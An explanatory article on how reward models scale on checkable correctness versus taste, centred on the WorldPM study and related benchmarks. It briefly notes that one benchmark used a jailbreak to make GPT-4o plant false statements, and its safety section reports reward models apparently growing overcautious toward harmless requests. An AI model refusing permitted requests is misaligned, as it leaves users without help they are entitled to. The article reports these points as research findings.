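# How reward models scale on checkable correctness and on taste

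## How reward models are trained and tested on two kinds of judgment

A reward model, which much of the literature calls a "preference model", is a language model that predicts which of two responses to a prompt people will prefer. Companies that build chat assistants use reward models as a stand-in for human judges. People compare a limited number of responses, the reward model learns from their choices, and its scores then guide the assistant's training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

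People may prefer one response to another because it is right and the other is wrong, or because both are fine and one reads better. This difference matters when developers make reward models larger. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of forum answers. They found gains on tests of correctness, most broadly in the largest model, but roughly none on tests of taste. Interpreting this finding requires knowing how a reward model learns and who or what decides which response in a test is better.

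### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response someone preferred. To build a reward model, engineers usually take a pretrained language model (the base model) and replace its last layer. The old layer produced probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). The new layer turns the model's internal state at the final token of a response into a single number, and a higher number means a better response. This kind of model is called a scalar reward model, and it writes no text. Generative reward models write their judgments as text. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds.

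In the usual set-up the training data contain no target scores, only winners and losers. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two responses have scores r₀ and r₁, the probability that a person prefers response 0 is

$$P = \text{sigmoid}(r_0 - r_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_0 - r_1)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The Bradley-Terry loss, or BT loss, is the average of −log P over all the pairs, where P is the probability the model assigned to the response people chose. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this average. A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so that number is a useful baseline.

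*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example with real scores from an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer has about a 50% chance of being preferred to the short wrong answer and a 45.5% chance of being preferred to the long one.

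The formula uses only the difference between scores. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding any constant to every score for a given prompt would therefore not change any prediction. This means a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't show which response is better.

The other limit is that giving each response one score ranks all responses to a prompt in a single order. A group of people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no three scores can reproduce that. On four datasets of such circular preferences, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports accuracies between 50% and 63% for Bradley-Terry reward models and 100% for an alternative design. Circular preferences cannot arise when labels only separate right answers from wrong ones, so this limit affects only judgments of taste. Because the datasets contain only circular preferences, they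 don't show how common such preferences are among real people.

Developers use a reward model's scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the policy) generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the above-average ones more likely while penalizing the policy for drifting too far from the starting model. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without any retraining.

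A reward model is therefore best judged by the policy it is used to train, but Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call training and testing a policy for every candidate prohibitively expensive. Researchers instead use test sets of labelled pairs and measure accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model ranks the preferred response higher. Accuracy is only a rough guide to the results of reinforcement learning, as *RewardBench 2* (2025) found for one standard algorithm.

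### Where checkable labels come from

A checkable judgment is a choice between two responses where a test, a reference answer or a fact can show which is correct. Suppose a user asks whether 2100 will be a leap year. One response says no, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The other says yes, because 2100 is divisible by 4. The second response sounds reasonable, but the rule for century years shows that it is wrong.

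Frick and colleagues built their correctness sets, part of a benchmark called PPE, from five existing collections of problems covering general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, Python programming and following explicit instructions. For each prompt, they sampled 32 answers from the same language model, and they did this with four different models. They marked each answer as correct or incorrect by running unit tests (small programs that check whether code does what it should) or by matching it against a reference answer. They then drew five pairs of answers, each with one correct and one incorrect, for every prompt that passed their filters.

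Both responses come from the same model because, if a strong model wrote all the good answers and a weak one wrote all the bad ones, a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. Sampling also produces mistakes that language models make without being told to, which are the kind a reward model will have to score in use.

Even so, an automatic check can mark a response correct when its reasoning is nonsensical, because a model that guesses at a multiple-choice question will sometimes pick the letter that matches the reference answer. Frick and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right.

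Style can also distort tests of correctness. When Wang and colleagues used the programming set for *WorldPM*, they noticed odd swings in the results and traced them to answers from one of the four models, Claude 3 Haiku. Among those answers, length and correctness had a correlation of −0.62, so the shorter answer was usually the right one. A reward model that favoured short answers would have done well there without understanding the code. Wang and colleagues removed Claude 3 Haiku's answers from the set.

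In *RM-Bench*, Liu and colleagues used much the same method for code and mathematics, pairing a correct answer from GPT-4o with an incorrect one. Open conversation has no unit tests, so they had GPT-4o answer factual prompts, then used a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's training) to make it insert false statements into its own answers. Human annotators checked that the original answer was accurate and that the altered one contained the error. Fewer than 200 of the 519 prompts remained. Liu and colleagues also rewrote every response in three styles, from terse to long with formatting, so that they could compare a wrong answer in an attractive style with a right one in a plain style. In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues used only the responses in their original style.

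Tests with planted errors are one kind of adversarial test, in which the worse response looks good but is wrong, off-topic or incomplete. *WorldPM* separates three adversarial test sets from six "objective" ones, where the label comes from unit tests, answer keys or similar checks. Both groups count as checkable here, though the adversarial sets fit the term a little loosely, since nearly everyone can agree on whether a response is off-topic but no program computes it.

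### Where taste labels come from

A taste judgment rests on style, creativity or personal preference and has no independent right answer. Suppose someone wants one line for a colleague's fiftieth birthday card. One response is "Fifty, and still the only person who can fix the printer." The other wishes her a wonderful day and a year full of good things. Some people would prefer the joke and others wouldn't, so the label has to come from a judge. Researchers have used crowds, trained annotators and other language models as judges.

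The best-known crowd votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in May 2023 and was later renamed LMArena. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), it had gathered over 3 million votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, then votes for one, calls it a draw or rejects both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation cannot sway it. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by the site's operators Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, reports that the crowd's votes agree well with those of expert raters.

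Frick and colleagues built the human-preference half of PPE from 16,038 of these votes, which 6,120 people cast on answers from 20 models. They exclude ties when computing accuracy. Voters receive no instructions and aren't asked to explain their choices.

By contrast, the chip company Nvidia tightly controlled how its HelpSteer2 dataset was labeled. About 1,000 annotators in the United States followed written guidelines, and at least three of them rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. When their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated the response, and Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most closely. If those still differed by more than two points, they discarded the sample. In total, they removed about half of all annotations. Filtering makes the labels cleaner, which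 helps because disagreement between raters limits how accurate any model can be. It also restricts the labels to the part of taste on which three raters agree.

The RMB benchmark uses GPT-4 as the judge. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 list five features that a good answer to each prompt should have, then grade each response on a five-point scale by how well it met them. Two responses form a pair if their grades differ, but by less than 2.5, which excludes the easy cases. When three human annotators judged a sample of the pairs on helpfulness, GPT-4's choice matched theirs 75.4% of the time. A reward model that agreed perfectly with these annotators would therefore be marked wrong on about one pair in four.

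### Where the line blurs

Many real choices involve both correctness and taste. A parent might ask for an explanation of why the sky is blue, fit for a six-year-old. One response explains, correctly but drily, that air scatters blue light more than red. The other tells a charming but false story in which the sky is a mirror for the sea. If the parent picks the story, the label is the same whether they missed the error or noticed it and decided that a six-year-old would listen to the story but not the physics.

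Of the 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes in PPE, 2,564 are on mathematics prompts, which often have a right answer regardless of the voter's preference. *WorldPM* reproduces one such vote, on a prompt that asked for a proof or disproof of a claim about whole numbers: if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The voter chose a response that purported to prove the claim. The claim is false, and the losing response gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13.

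In another case, the user asked for a short browser script, with only the code. The voter chose a short response that did not work over a longer one that did. The voter may have made a mistake, or may have preferred the shorter response without running it. Wang and colleagues picked these cases by hand and do not say how many others there are.

The supposedly subjective labels in HelpSteer2 are even more closely tied to correctness. The helpfulness rating correlates at 0.943 with the correctness rating but at only 0.06 with verbosity. The annotators were mostly rewarding answers they believed to be accurate. Their judgments of accuracy are still a weaker check than a unit test, so Nvidia's team filtered out prompts containing code, which the annotators lacked the expertise to assess.

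In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) drew an early version of this distinction, between "binary" tasks, which have correct answers, and "ranked" tasks, which have better and worse ones. They acknowledged that code fits both categories, since it either passes its tests or fails them but also varies in quality.

Researchers in effect classify a test set as correctness or taste by where its labels came from. Someone verified the labels in a checkable set but only judged the pairs in a taste set, and an unknown share of those judgments concern plain facts. If reward models improve on checkable sets and stall on taste sets, part of the stall could come from correct rankings that are scored as errors because the labels are wrong.

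### Why accuracy and loss can disagree

Most benchmarks report accuracy, whereas *WorldPM* reports scaling trends in BT loss. The two measures usually move together, but they can diverge because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while the loss also depends on the margin between the scores.

Take a reward model that ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly, always with the same gap between the two scores. Its accuracy is 70% whatever the gap. Its loss is 0.7 times the loss on a pair it gets right plus 0.3 times the loss on a pair it gets wrong:

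| Score margin | Loss on a correct pair | Loss on a wrong pair | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.356 | 1.206 | 0.611 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.613 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 0.949 | 70% |

With a margin of 3 on every pair, the model assigns a 95% probability to the response it scores higher, but it is right 70% of the time. Its loss is 0.949, worse than the 0.693 of a model that gives all responses equal scores. At 70% accuracy, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.85, where the predicted probability is also 70%. Statisticians call such a model calibrated. A calibrated model with only 60% accuracy would have a loss of 0.673, lower than the overconfident model's despite being less accurate.

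Askell and colleagues found that all but the smallest of their reward models for summaries were very well calibrated, but they checked this on summaries like those in the training data. The models may be less well calibrated on unfamiliar test sets. If loss rises with model size, the larger models may be making more wrong rankings, or the same number of wrong rankings at larger margins.

Doubtful labels make this worse. For the false proof, the *WorldPM* reward model gave −1.84 to the response the voter chose and 0.76 to the sound counterexample. The model ranked the pair correctly, but the label makes it count as one error in the accuracy score. The pair's BT loss is 2.67, about the total for 37 correctly ranked pairs with the same margin. If a reward model gets better at spotting errors and penalizes them by wider score margins, its loss can therefore rise on a test set whose voters missed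 those errors.

### Forum votes as training data

Paid annotation is too expensive to supply millions of pairs. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic got around this by adding a stage called preference pre-training between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning on curated labels. They used about 8 million pairs built from votes on StackExchange and Reddit and from Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. They mainly wanted to know how far this reduced the number of curated labels needed afterwards. With only 500 labelled pairs for fine-tuning, models above roughly a billion parameters clearly benefited from the extra stage.

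The 2021 work treated how the pre-training itself scales as a side matter, in an appendix that plots loss against model size up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model falls off the trend, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Wang and colleagues say in *WorldPM* that the 2021 work left this scaling unexplored, which is slightly too strong. But the plot covers only held-out pairs from the same forums and from Wikipedia, so it could not show whether a larger model trained on more votes would also be better at judging a proof or a birthday message.

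## The WorldPM experiment and its three scaling patterns

In May 2025, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University published the test that the 2021 work had left out. They trained reward models of three sizes on forum votes and, throughout training, measured each model's loss on twelve test sets that other groups had built from other material.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that a language model's loss in predicting the next token falls predictably as the model, its training data and its computing budget grow. Wang and colleagues based their design on this research to find out whether the same holds for predicting preferences.

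### Fifteen million pairs of forum answers

StackExchange is a network of more than 170 question-and-answer sites, and most of its content comes from two of them, one on programming and one on mathematics. Users vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can accept one answer. Wang and colleagues scored each answer by subtracting downvotes from upvotes and counting an acceptance as one extra upvote. They then randomly drew two answers to the same question and labelled the one with the higher score as preferred. Most posts have only one answer and couldn't be used, which left about 15 million pairs. The team chose StackExchange over Reddit and Quora because small trial runs on its data did better on outside tests.

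The votes reflect both correctness and taste. In one training pair, a user asks whether every continuous function from the rational numbers to the rational numbers extends to a continuous function on the real numbers. The answer with 16 votes gives a counterexample. The answer with 6 votes starts with yes, then adds a condition that not every such function meets. In another pair, a beginner asks where a web developer can start freelancing, and two sensible pieces of advice have 11 and 8 votes. The model receives the same kind of label for both pairs.

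To test whether a lead of one or two votes is too weak to learn from, Wang and colleagues sorted pairs by the size of the lead and trained a model on each group. The model trained on leads of one or two votes agreed with 63.1% of the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE, and the one trained on leads of eleven or more agreed with 62.5%. They concluded that the size of the lead doesn't matter. This slightly overstates the result, because on RewardBench, a benchmark covering chat, reasoning and safety, the model trained on narrow leads scored 79.9% and the one trained on wide leads scored 85.2%.

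The base models were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters (1.5B, 7B and 72B). Each trained on the data once, in 1,536 steps of about 10,000 pairs, so none could lower its training loss by memorising pairs it had already seen.

All three model sizes used the same learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model's weights. The published comparisons of learning rates and batch sizes used only the 7B model. Its results hardly changed with the learning rate but improved with larger batches, up to 40,000 pairs. However, every run in the batch-size comparison lasted 256 steps, so the run with the largest batches also trained on 16 times as many pairs as the run with the smallest.

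The learning rate rose during the first tenth of training and then stayed constant, so one long run can be treated as a series of shorter ones. For example, a copy of the model saved after 5 million pairs should be close to what a run on only 5 million pairs would have produced. This approximation is less reliable for roughly the first 1.5 million pairs, when the learning rate was still rising.

On held-out pairs from StackExchange, accuracy in predicting the forum's votes rose with both model size and training data. The 72B model's training loss also dropped suddenly late in the run. The three patterns concern how well this learning carries over to labels from other sources.

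### What a power law in test loss means

Wang and colleagues describe the falling curves as power laws. Under a power law, the loss after training on D pairs is

$$L(D) = A \cdot D^{-\alpha}$$

where A sets the overall level and α sets how quickly the loss falls. Doubling the data always multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2 to the power of −α. The numbers in this table are invented. In the middle column, each doubling multiplies the loss by 0.95, which corresponds to an α of about 0.074. In the last column, each doubling subtracts 0.03.

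| Training pairs | Loss under a power law | Loss with a fixed drop per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 million | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| 4 million | 0.542 | 0.540 |
| 8 million | 0.514 | 0.510 |
| 16 million | 0.489 | 0.480 |

Under a power law, loss keeps falling as the data grows, but each doubling needs twice as many new pairs as the one before and removes slightly less loss. At the rate in the middle column, halving the loss would take nearly 12,000 times as much data.

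A power law is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) used this check on the losses of 117 language models and found nearly straight lines. The evidence in *WorldPM* is looser, because the caption of its main figure mentions a logarithmic scale only for the amount of data, and the text gives no fitted value of α. As the table shows, a power law and a fixed drop per doubling differ by only 0.009 after four doublings, so they are hard to tell apart on curves of this length. The curves can still show whether loss keeps falling as the data double, which is enough to compare correctness and taste.

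### Adversarial tests: improvement at every size

Loss fell for all three models on all three adversarial test sets. The chat portion of RM-Bench contains planted factual errors, OffsetBias contains well-written responses that are wrong or off-topic, and LLMBar contains subtly flawed responses designed to mislead a judge. For example, if a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, the worse response might be a polished guide to washing wool that never mentions the stain.

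Even the 1.5B model improved on these sets as it was trained on more votes. Wang and colleagues report accuracy of around 90% on the RM-Bench set and OffsetBias before any fine-tuning on curated labels. They suggest that reward models give high scores to attractive but faulty responses partly because the models were trained on too little data.

The RM-Bench chat set is small. At 90% accuracy on 200 pairs, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a small gap between two models on this set could easily be due to chance. A decline across three test sets and three model sizes is much harder to explain that way.

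### Objective tests: improvement that depends on size

Results on the six objective sets differed by model size. The table summarises Wang and colleagues' description of how loss changed as training data increased. They do not separately describe the 7B model's results on MATH and MMLU-Pro.

| Test set | What the problems involve | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Plus | Short Python programs | No improvement | Weak improvement | Improvement |
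| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | No improvement | Weak improvement | Improvement |
| HumanEvalPack | Programming | No improvement | Worsening | Improvement |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | No improvement | Worsening | Improvement |
| MATH | Mathematics | No improvement | – | Improvement |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | No improvement | – | Improvement |

Training on forum votes helped the 72B model judge science answers but increased the 7B model's loss. A team that had run only the 7B experiment would reasonably have concluded that forum votes were bad training data for this purpose.

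Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to difficulty, arguing that harder tests need larger models before extra data helps. This fits GPQA, whose questions require specialist knowledge. It is less convincing for code, because the 7B model's loss moved in opposite directions on MBPP-Plus and HumanEvalPack, which both test programming. The two sets also differ in that MBPP-Plus uses responses from three language models, after the removal of Claude 3 Haiku's answers, while the HumanEvalPack pairs in RM-Bench come from GPT-4o. A stronger model's errors may be harder to spot even when the programming task is no harder.

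Overconfidence could have raised the 7B model's loss even if the model ranked no more pairs wrongly. In one of the team's trial runs, a 7B model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs averaged 62.1% accuracy on PPE's five correctness sets. At that accuracy, wider score margins soon raise the loss.

This ambiguity matters less for the 72B model. Its long decline in loss on six sets is good evidence that it was ranking more pairs correctly, or at least that its confidence was becoming better matched to its accuracy. Wang and colleagues call the pattern "emergent", a term for abilities that small models lack and larger ones have.

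### Subjective tests: an early plateau

More training data did not steadily lower the loss on any of the three subjective sets, which use Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings and GPT-4's choices in RMB. Wang and colleagues report that loss levelled off at around 3 million pairs, a fifth of the training data. After that, it stayed level or rose. The 1.5B model's results differ clearly from those of the larger models, but the 7B and 72B models hardly differ from each other, despite a tenfold difference in parameters.

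The same training runs produced the gains on science and mathematics. Between 3 million and 15 million pairs, the 72B model kept getting better at recognising correct answers, but not at predicting what these raters would choose.

The plateau is well above chance. After 800,000 StackExchange pairs, the 7B model in the trial run already agreed with 62.8% of Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 60.2% for ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model with 8 billion parameters. Early training on forum votes evidently taught the 7B model something about what people like.

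Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, the documentation for the released model, offers an explanation for why loss didn't improve on tests of taste. A rater weighs many qualities at once, so a reward model could get better at predicting choices that depend on some qualities and worse at predicting choices that depend on others. Suppose half the choices in a test depend on relevance and half on length. If loss falls from 0.60 to 0.50 on the first half and rises from 0.60 to 0.70 on the second, the average stays at 0.60.

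HelpSteer2 allows a partial check because its annotators rated five qualities separately. Loss on the verbosity and complexity ratings rose during training, as the reward model gave less credit for length. These increases would cancel out in the average only if loss on another quality fell. But loss on helpfulness did not fall, and the results for correctness and coherence closely follow those for helpfulness. HelpSteer2 therefore supports only the half of the explanation in which loss rises on some qualities. Loss could still fall on others in Chatbot Arena, where voters give no reasons, so their judgments can't be separated by quality.

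Length and formatting account for some of the similarity between the two larger models. After a statistical correction for these two factors, the 72B model outperforms the 7B model on the two sets with human labels, but more training data still brings no improvement.

Another group's comparison supports this. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) tested seven existing reward models on RewardBench 2, which in this comparison mostly measures correctness, and on DailyBench, a new collection of everyday requests where the better answer is a matter of preference. Scores ranged from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2 but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on DailyBench. Two of the models, both with 8 billion parameters, were 12.8 points apart on RewardBench 2 and nearly level on DailyBench. The seven models differ in training data and method, so the comparison provides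 little evidence about the effect of size, but it shows that one reward model can be much better than another at recognising correct answers and no better at predicting taste.

### How the grouping affects the result

Wang and colleagues chose the three categories, and some test sets could have been put in a different one. The clearest case is the chat portion of RM-Bench, which counts as adversarial because its wrong answers are meant to deceive, even though spotting a planted factual error is a checkable judgment.

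Moving it to the objective group would change one of the paper's main findings, that the 1.5B model fails on every objective test, because the model's loss fell on this one. Small reward models would then seem able to learn some judgments of correctness from forum votes, such as noticing a false statement in a factual answer, but not others, such as finding the mistake in a physics problem. The 72B model would still improve on every objective test.

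HelpSteer2 poses the opposite problem. Although it belongs to the subjective group, its helpfulness ratings are almost perfectly correlated with its correctness ratings. If larger models and more data improved judgments of correctness in general, loss on HelpSteer2 should have fallen, but it didn't.

The 72B model thus got better at choosing answers that pass a unit test or match an answer key, but not at choosing answers that annotators believed to be correct. One possible reason is that the annotators made mistakes. Another is that the HelpSteer2 team removed prompts containing code, an area where the 72B model improved. Either way, the WorldPM results divide more cleanly by whether someone verified the label than by whether the question was about correctness or taste.

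### Safety tests fit none of the patterns

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report that on RewardBench's safety set, the 1.5B model's loss kept falling, while the 7B and 72B models improved and then levelled off with accuracy above 90%. The larger models may have levelled off because the test had become too easy for them.

On the harmlessness portion of RMB, loss fell for the 1.5B model, levelled off for the 7B model and rose for the 72B model. This is the reverse of the pattern on the objective tests, where only the largest model improved throughout.

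RM-Bench helps narrow down the cause because it separates two kinds of request. Some are harmful, and the better response refuses them. Others only sound harmful, such as asking how to kill a computer process, and the better response answers them. Loss on the harmful requests fell and then levelled off, while loss on the harmless ones rose late in training. RMB's set contains both kinds, so the harmless requests may explain why the 72B model got worse on it.

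Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing caution. They speculate that a model might treat a harmless question as risky, for instance because an answer about weapons in a game could also apply to real ones. They did not test this, and it is unclear why votes on programming and mathematics answers would teach a model to prefer refusals. Accuracy on several of the safety sets also declined late in training, so overconfidence alone cannot explain the higher loss.

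These results matter for the broader comparison because judging a refusal depends on a rule about what an assistant should help with, rather than on provable correctness or personal taste. StackExchange voters were not applying any such rule when they chose between two answers.

### Three sizes, one model family and one forum

Every claim about model size in *WorldPM* is based on three models. The finding that size makes little difference to taste depends on comparing the 7B model with the 72B model. So does the finding that gains on the hardest objective tests appear only at large scale, and there is no model between those sizes to show whether the gains arrive gradually or at a particular size. By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Code* used 117 combinations of model size and data to estimate a trend. *WorldPM* also reports no repeat runs, which would have shown how much the curves vary by chance.

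All three models belong to the Qwen2.5 family. A reward model needs scientific knowledge to recognize a correct answer to a science question, and much of that knowledge comes from pretraining. A family pretrained on different data might therefore need more or fewer parameters to show the same gains.

The training data have a similar limit. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on StackExchange's programming site, its mathematics site and the rest of the network, and found little difference between them on outside tests. The model trained only on mathematics agreed with 62.9% of Chatbot Arena votes, almost the same as the model trained on the full mixture. They conclude that preferences carry over between subjects. But users on all these sites vote on answers to questions, and moderators filter out replies with little substance. The scaling runs included no votes on short stories or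 jokes, which might teach a reward model more about taste. Wang and colleagues also call their dataset of about 30 billion tokens modest compared with the trillions used in ordinary pretraining.

The paper shows the scaling curves only as plots, and its tables cover trial runs and later fine-tuning. A reader can therefore see that two curves lie close together but cannot calculate the gap precisely. The curves are also not easy to reproduce, because Qwen's documentation lists the finished 72B model and three fine-tuned versions of it, but not the two smaller models or the checkpoints saved during training.

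Wang and colleagues posted the paper on 15 May 2025 and revised it three days later. As of October 2026, it appears to have no peer-reviewed version, later revision or independent replication. Other researchers have used the model without repeating the experiment. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), for example, uses a fine-tuned version of WorldPM-72B as one of its baseline reward models.

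*Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, a related study, replaces votes with ordinary web text and trains models to prefer certain continuations of a document over others. Training on only 11 million tokens of mathematical text steadily improved scores on both versions of RewardBench, across several model families and sizes. This supports the idea that reward models can improve without curated labels, but neither version of RewardBench measures taste separately.

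In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) study creative writing, which is closer to a question of taste. They trained generative reward models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to judge creative writing, then used them to train policies. When the reward models gave only a verdict, without written reasoning, larger ones produced policies whose stories scored higher. Increasing the reward model's size helped even when it was already larger than the policy.

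But the scores came from a 32-billion-parameter language model that had also labelled the training data for the smaller reward models. It had learned from Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of the votes held back for testing. Raychev and colleagues therefore show that size helps when a reward model learns the preferences of one consistent judge. The Chatbot Arena votes on which WorldPM stopped improving came from thousands of people, each with their own idea of a good answer.

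## Why accuracy on checkable judgments rises, and whether it jumps

The usual explanation for the 72B model's gains in science, mathematics and code is that larger base models know more and reason better, so they can notice errors that smaller ones miss, and that preference training then teaches the reward model to score responses lower when they contain errors. Wang and colleagues hint at this when they write that larger models are needed to "elicit preferences for objective knowledge". They don't test the idea directly, but some of their fine-tuning results are relevant to it.

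### How a reward model comes to prefer the right answer

Suppose a user drives to another town at 60 km/h, returns by the same road at 40 km/h and asks for the average speed. One response gives 48 km/h, using the example of a town 120 km away. The trip there takes two hours and the trip back takes three, so the user drives 240 km in five hours. The other response gives 50 km/h, with a heading, the formula for an average, the numbers substituted into it and a friendly reminder to check the units.

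Length, formatting and tone all favour the wrong response. To score the right one higher, a reward model has to detect that 50 is too high, because the two legs cover equal distances but take different times. A scalar reward model has to do this without writing out any working, and because it scores each response separately, it can't find the error by comparing the two.

The base model learns about speeds and averages in pretraining, where this knowledge helps it predict the next token. But the pretraining data also includes wrong answers, and the model learns to predict those too. In preference training, the loss falls if the model gives lower scores to responses in which it detects a mistake, because forum users tend to vote for answers that work.

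As an invented example, suppose a small reward model and a larger one both add 0.8 to a wrong response's score for its presentation, but subtract different amounts for its error. The small model barely detects the error and subtracts 0.2, so the wrong response leads by 0.6 and the right one has a 35% predicted chance of being preferred. The larger model detects the error clearly and subtracts 2, which puts the right response ahead by 1.2 and raises its chance to 77%.

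This could also explain why more forum votes made the 7B model worse on some tests. A model that can't detect the errors voters noticed can still reduce its training loss by learning which lengths and layouts tend to win. If it grows more confident in those cues, its loss will rise on a test where they don't predict the right answer. Wang and colleagues did not trace the 7B model's results to particular cues, so this is a guess.

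Their fine-tuning experiments provide better evidence. They trained 7B and 72B reward models on about 7,000 curated pairs from HelpSteer2, either directly or after training on the 15 million forum pairs. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly. MATH appears twice because PPE and RM-Bench have separate test sets based on it.

| Test set | 7B, HelpSteer2 only | 72B, HelpSteer2 only | 7B, forum votes first | 72B, forum votes first |
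|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 63.2 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 74.7 |
| GPQA | 55.4 | 58.0 | 56.6 | 59.3 |
| MATH (PPE) | 70.8 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 76.6 |
| MATH (RM-Bench) | 69.1 | 70.0 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| MBPP-Plus | 67.1 | 70.2 | 71.3 | 77.5 |
| HumanEvalPack | 55.9 | 61.2 | 57.7 | 69.3 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.1 | 62.2 | 63.8 | 65.5 |

When trained on HelpSteer2 alone, the 72B model beat the 7B model by almost seven points on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge, but the two scored nearly the same on mathematics. The larger base model is almost certainly better at mathematics, so the reward model apparently did not learn to use that skill from 7,000 helpfulness labels. Training on forum votes as well raised the 72B model's accuracy on HumanEvalPack by 8.1 points but the 7B model's by only 1.8, and it opened a gap of almost five points between the two models on PPE's mathematics pairs.

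The larger model can also lead without training on forum votes. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both sizes on RLHFlow, a collection of about 800,000 pairs, the 72B model led by 11.0 points on MMLU-Pro and 10.5 on HumanEvalPack.

In the RLHFlow runs, the 72B model led the 7B model by 11.5 points on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs but by only 0.3 on PPE's, which is harder to explain. One possible reason is that RM-Bench's answers come from GPT-4o and PPE's from four weaker models, whose mistakes a 7B model may catch as readily as a 72B model does. But both models ranked only about 79% of the PPE pairs correctly, so the larger one had plenty of room to do better.

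The hardest questions remain mostly unsolved even when size and training are combined. The best 72B model in these experiments, trained on both forum votes and RLHFlow, ranked 63.4% of the GPQA pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Mathematical text without preference labels

If preference training mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows, a little training might be enough, and the labels might not need to come from people. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, provides some evidence for both.

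The researchers cut mathematical web text into stretches of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each stretch are the prompt, and the remaining 1,024 are the preferred response. The rejected responses are the last 1,024 tokens of the other stretches in the same batch. A batch of 32 gives each prompt 31 rejected responses, for 992 comparisons in total. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss plus a small penalty that keeps scores close to zero.

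The full 11 million tokens make up only about 7,000 stretches of text, probably too few to teach a language model much new mathematics. Even so, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters gained up to 16.1 points on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, compared with up to 5.4 on safety and 7.4 on the other categories. These figures compare the model at its best point in training with the same model with an untrained final layer.

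The gain in mathematics was 16.1 points when the researchers allowed cuts in the middle of a sentence, but only 4.6 when they cut the text only between sentences. They attribute the difference to the false continuations. Cutting only between sentences meant discarding many stretches of text, so most of the false continuations in a batch came from unrelated pages, and a model could reject them by topic. When cuts could fall anywhere, many came from the same page and shared its topic and notation, so the model had to follow the text more closely. However, grammar also limits how a half-finished sentence can continue, so some of what the model learned may have had little to do with mathematics.

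The models trained on web text are still weak. Most RewardBench 2 questions require a model to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores about 25%. The 3B Llama model trained on web text scored 36.2% overall, while one that Skywork AI trained on curated preference pairs scored 74.7%. The web text produced about a sixth of the improvement that the curated data did.

The study's control experiment undercuts its further claim of large benefits for training policies. A 7B Qwen reward model trained on web text raised a 3B policy's accuracy on MATH from 26.8% to 42.0%. The same reward model with an untrained final layer raised it to 39.9%, so only about two of the 15 points came from what the reward model had learned from the web text.

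### Whether larger models gain the ability suddenly

Wang and colleagues cite *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) for the word "emergent." In that paper, Wei, Tay and colleagues stress that researchers can't predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. The GPQA and HumanEvalPack results fit this description, at least loosely, because the 7B model's loss rose with more data, which gave no indication that the 72B model's loss would fall.

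In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) use "emergent" for changes that are both sharp and unpredictable. They argue that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

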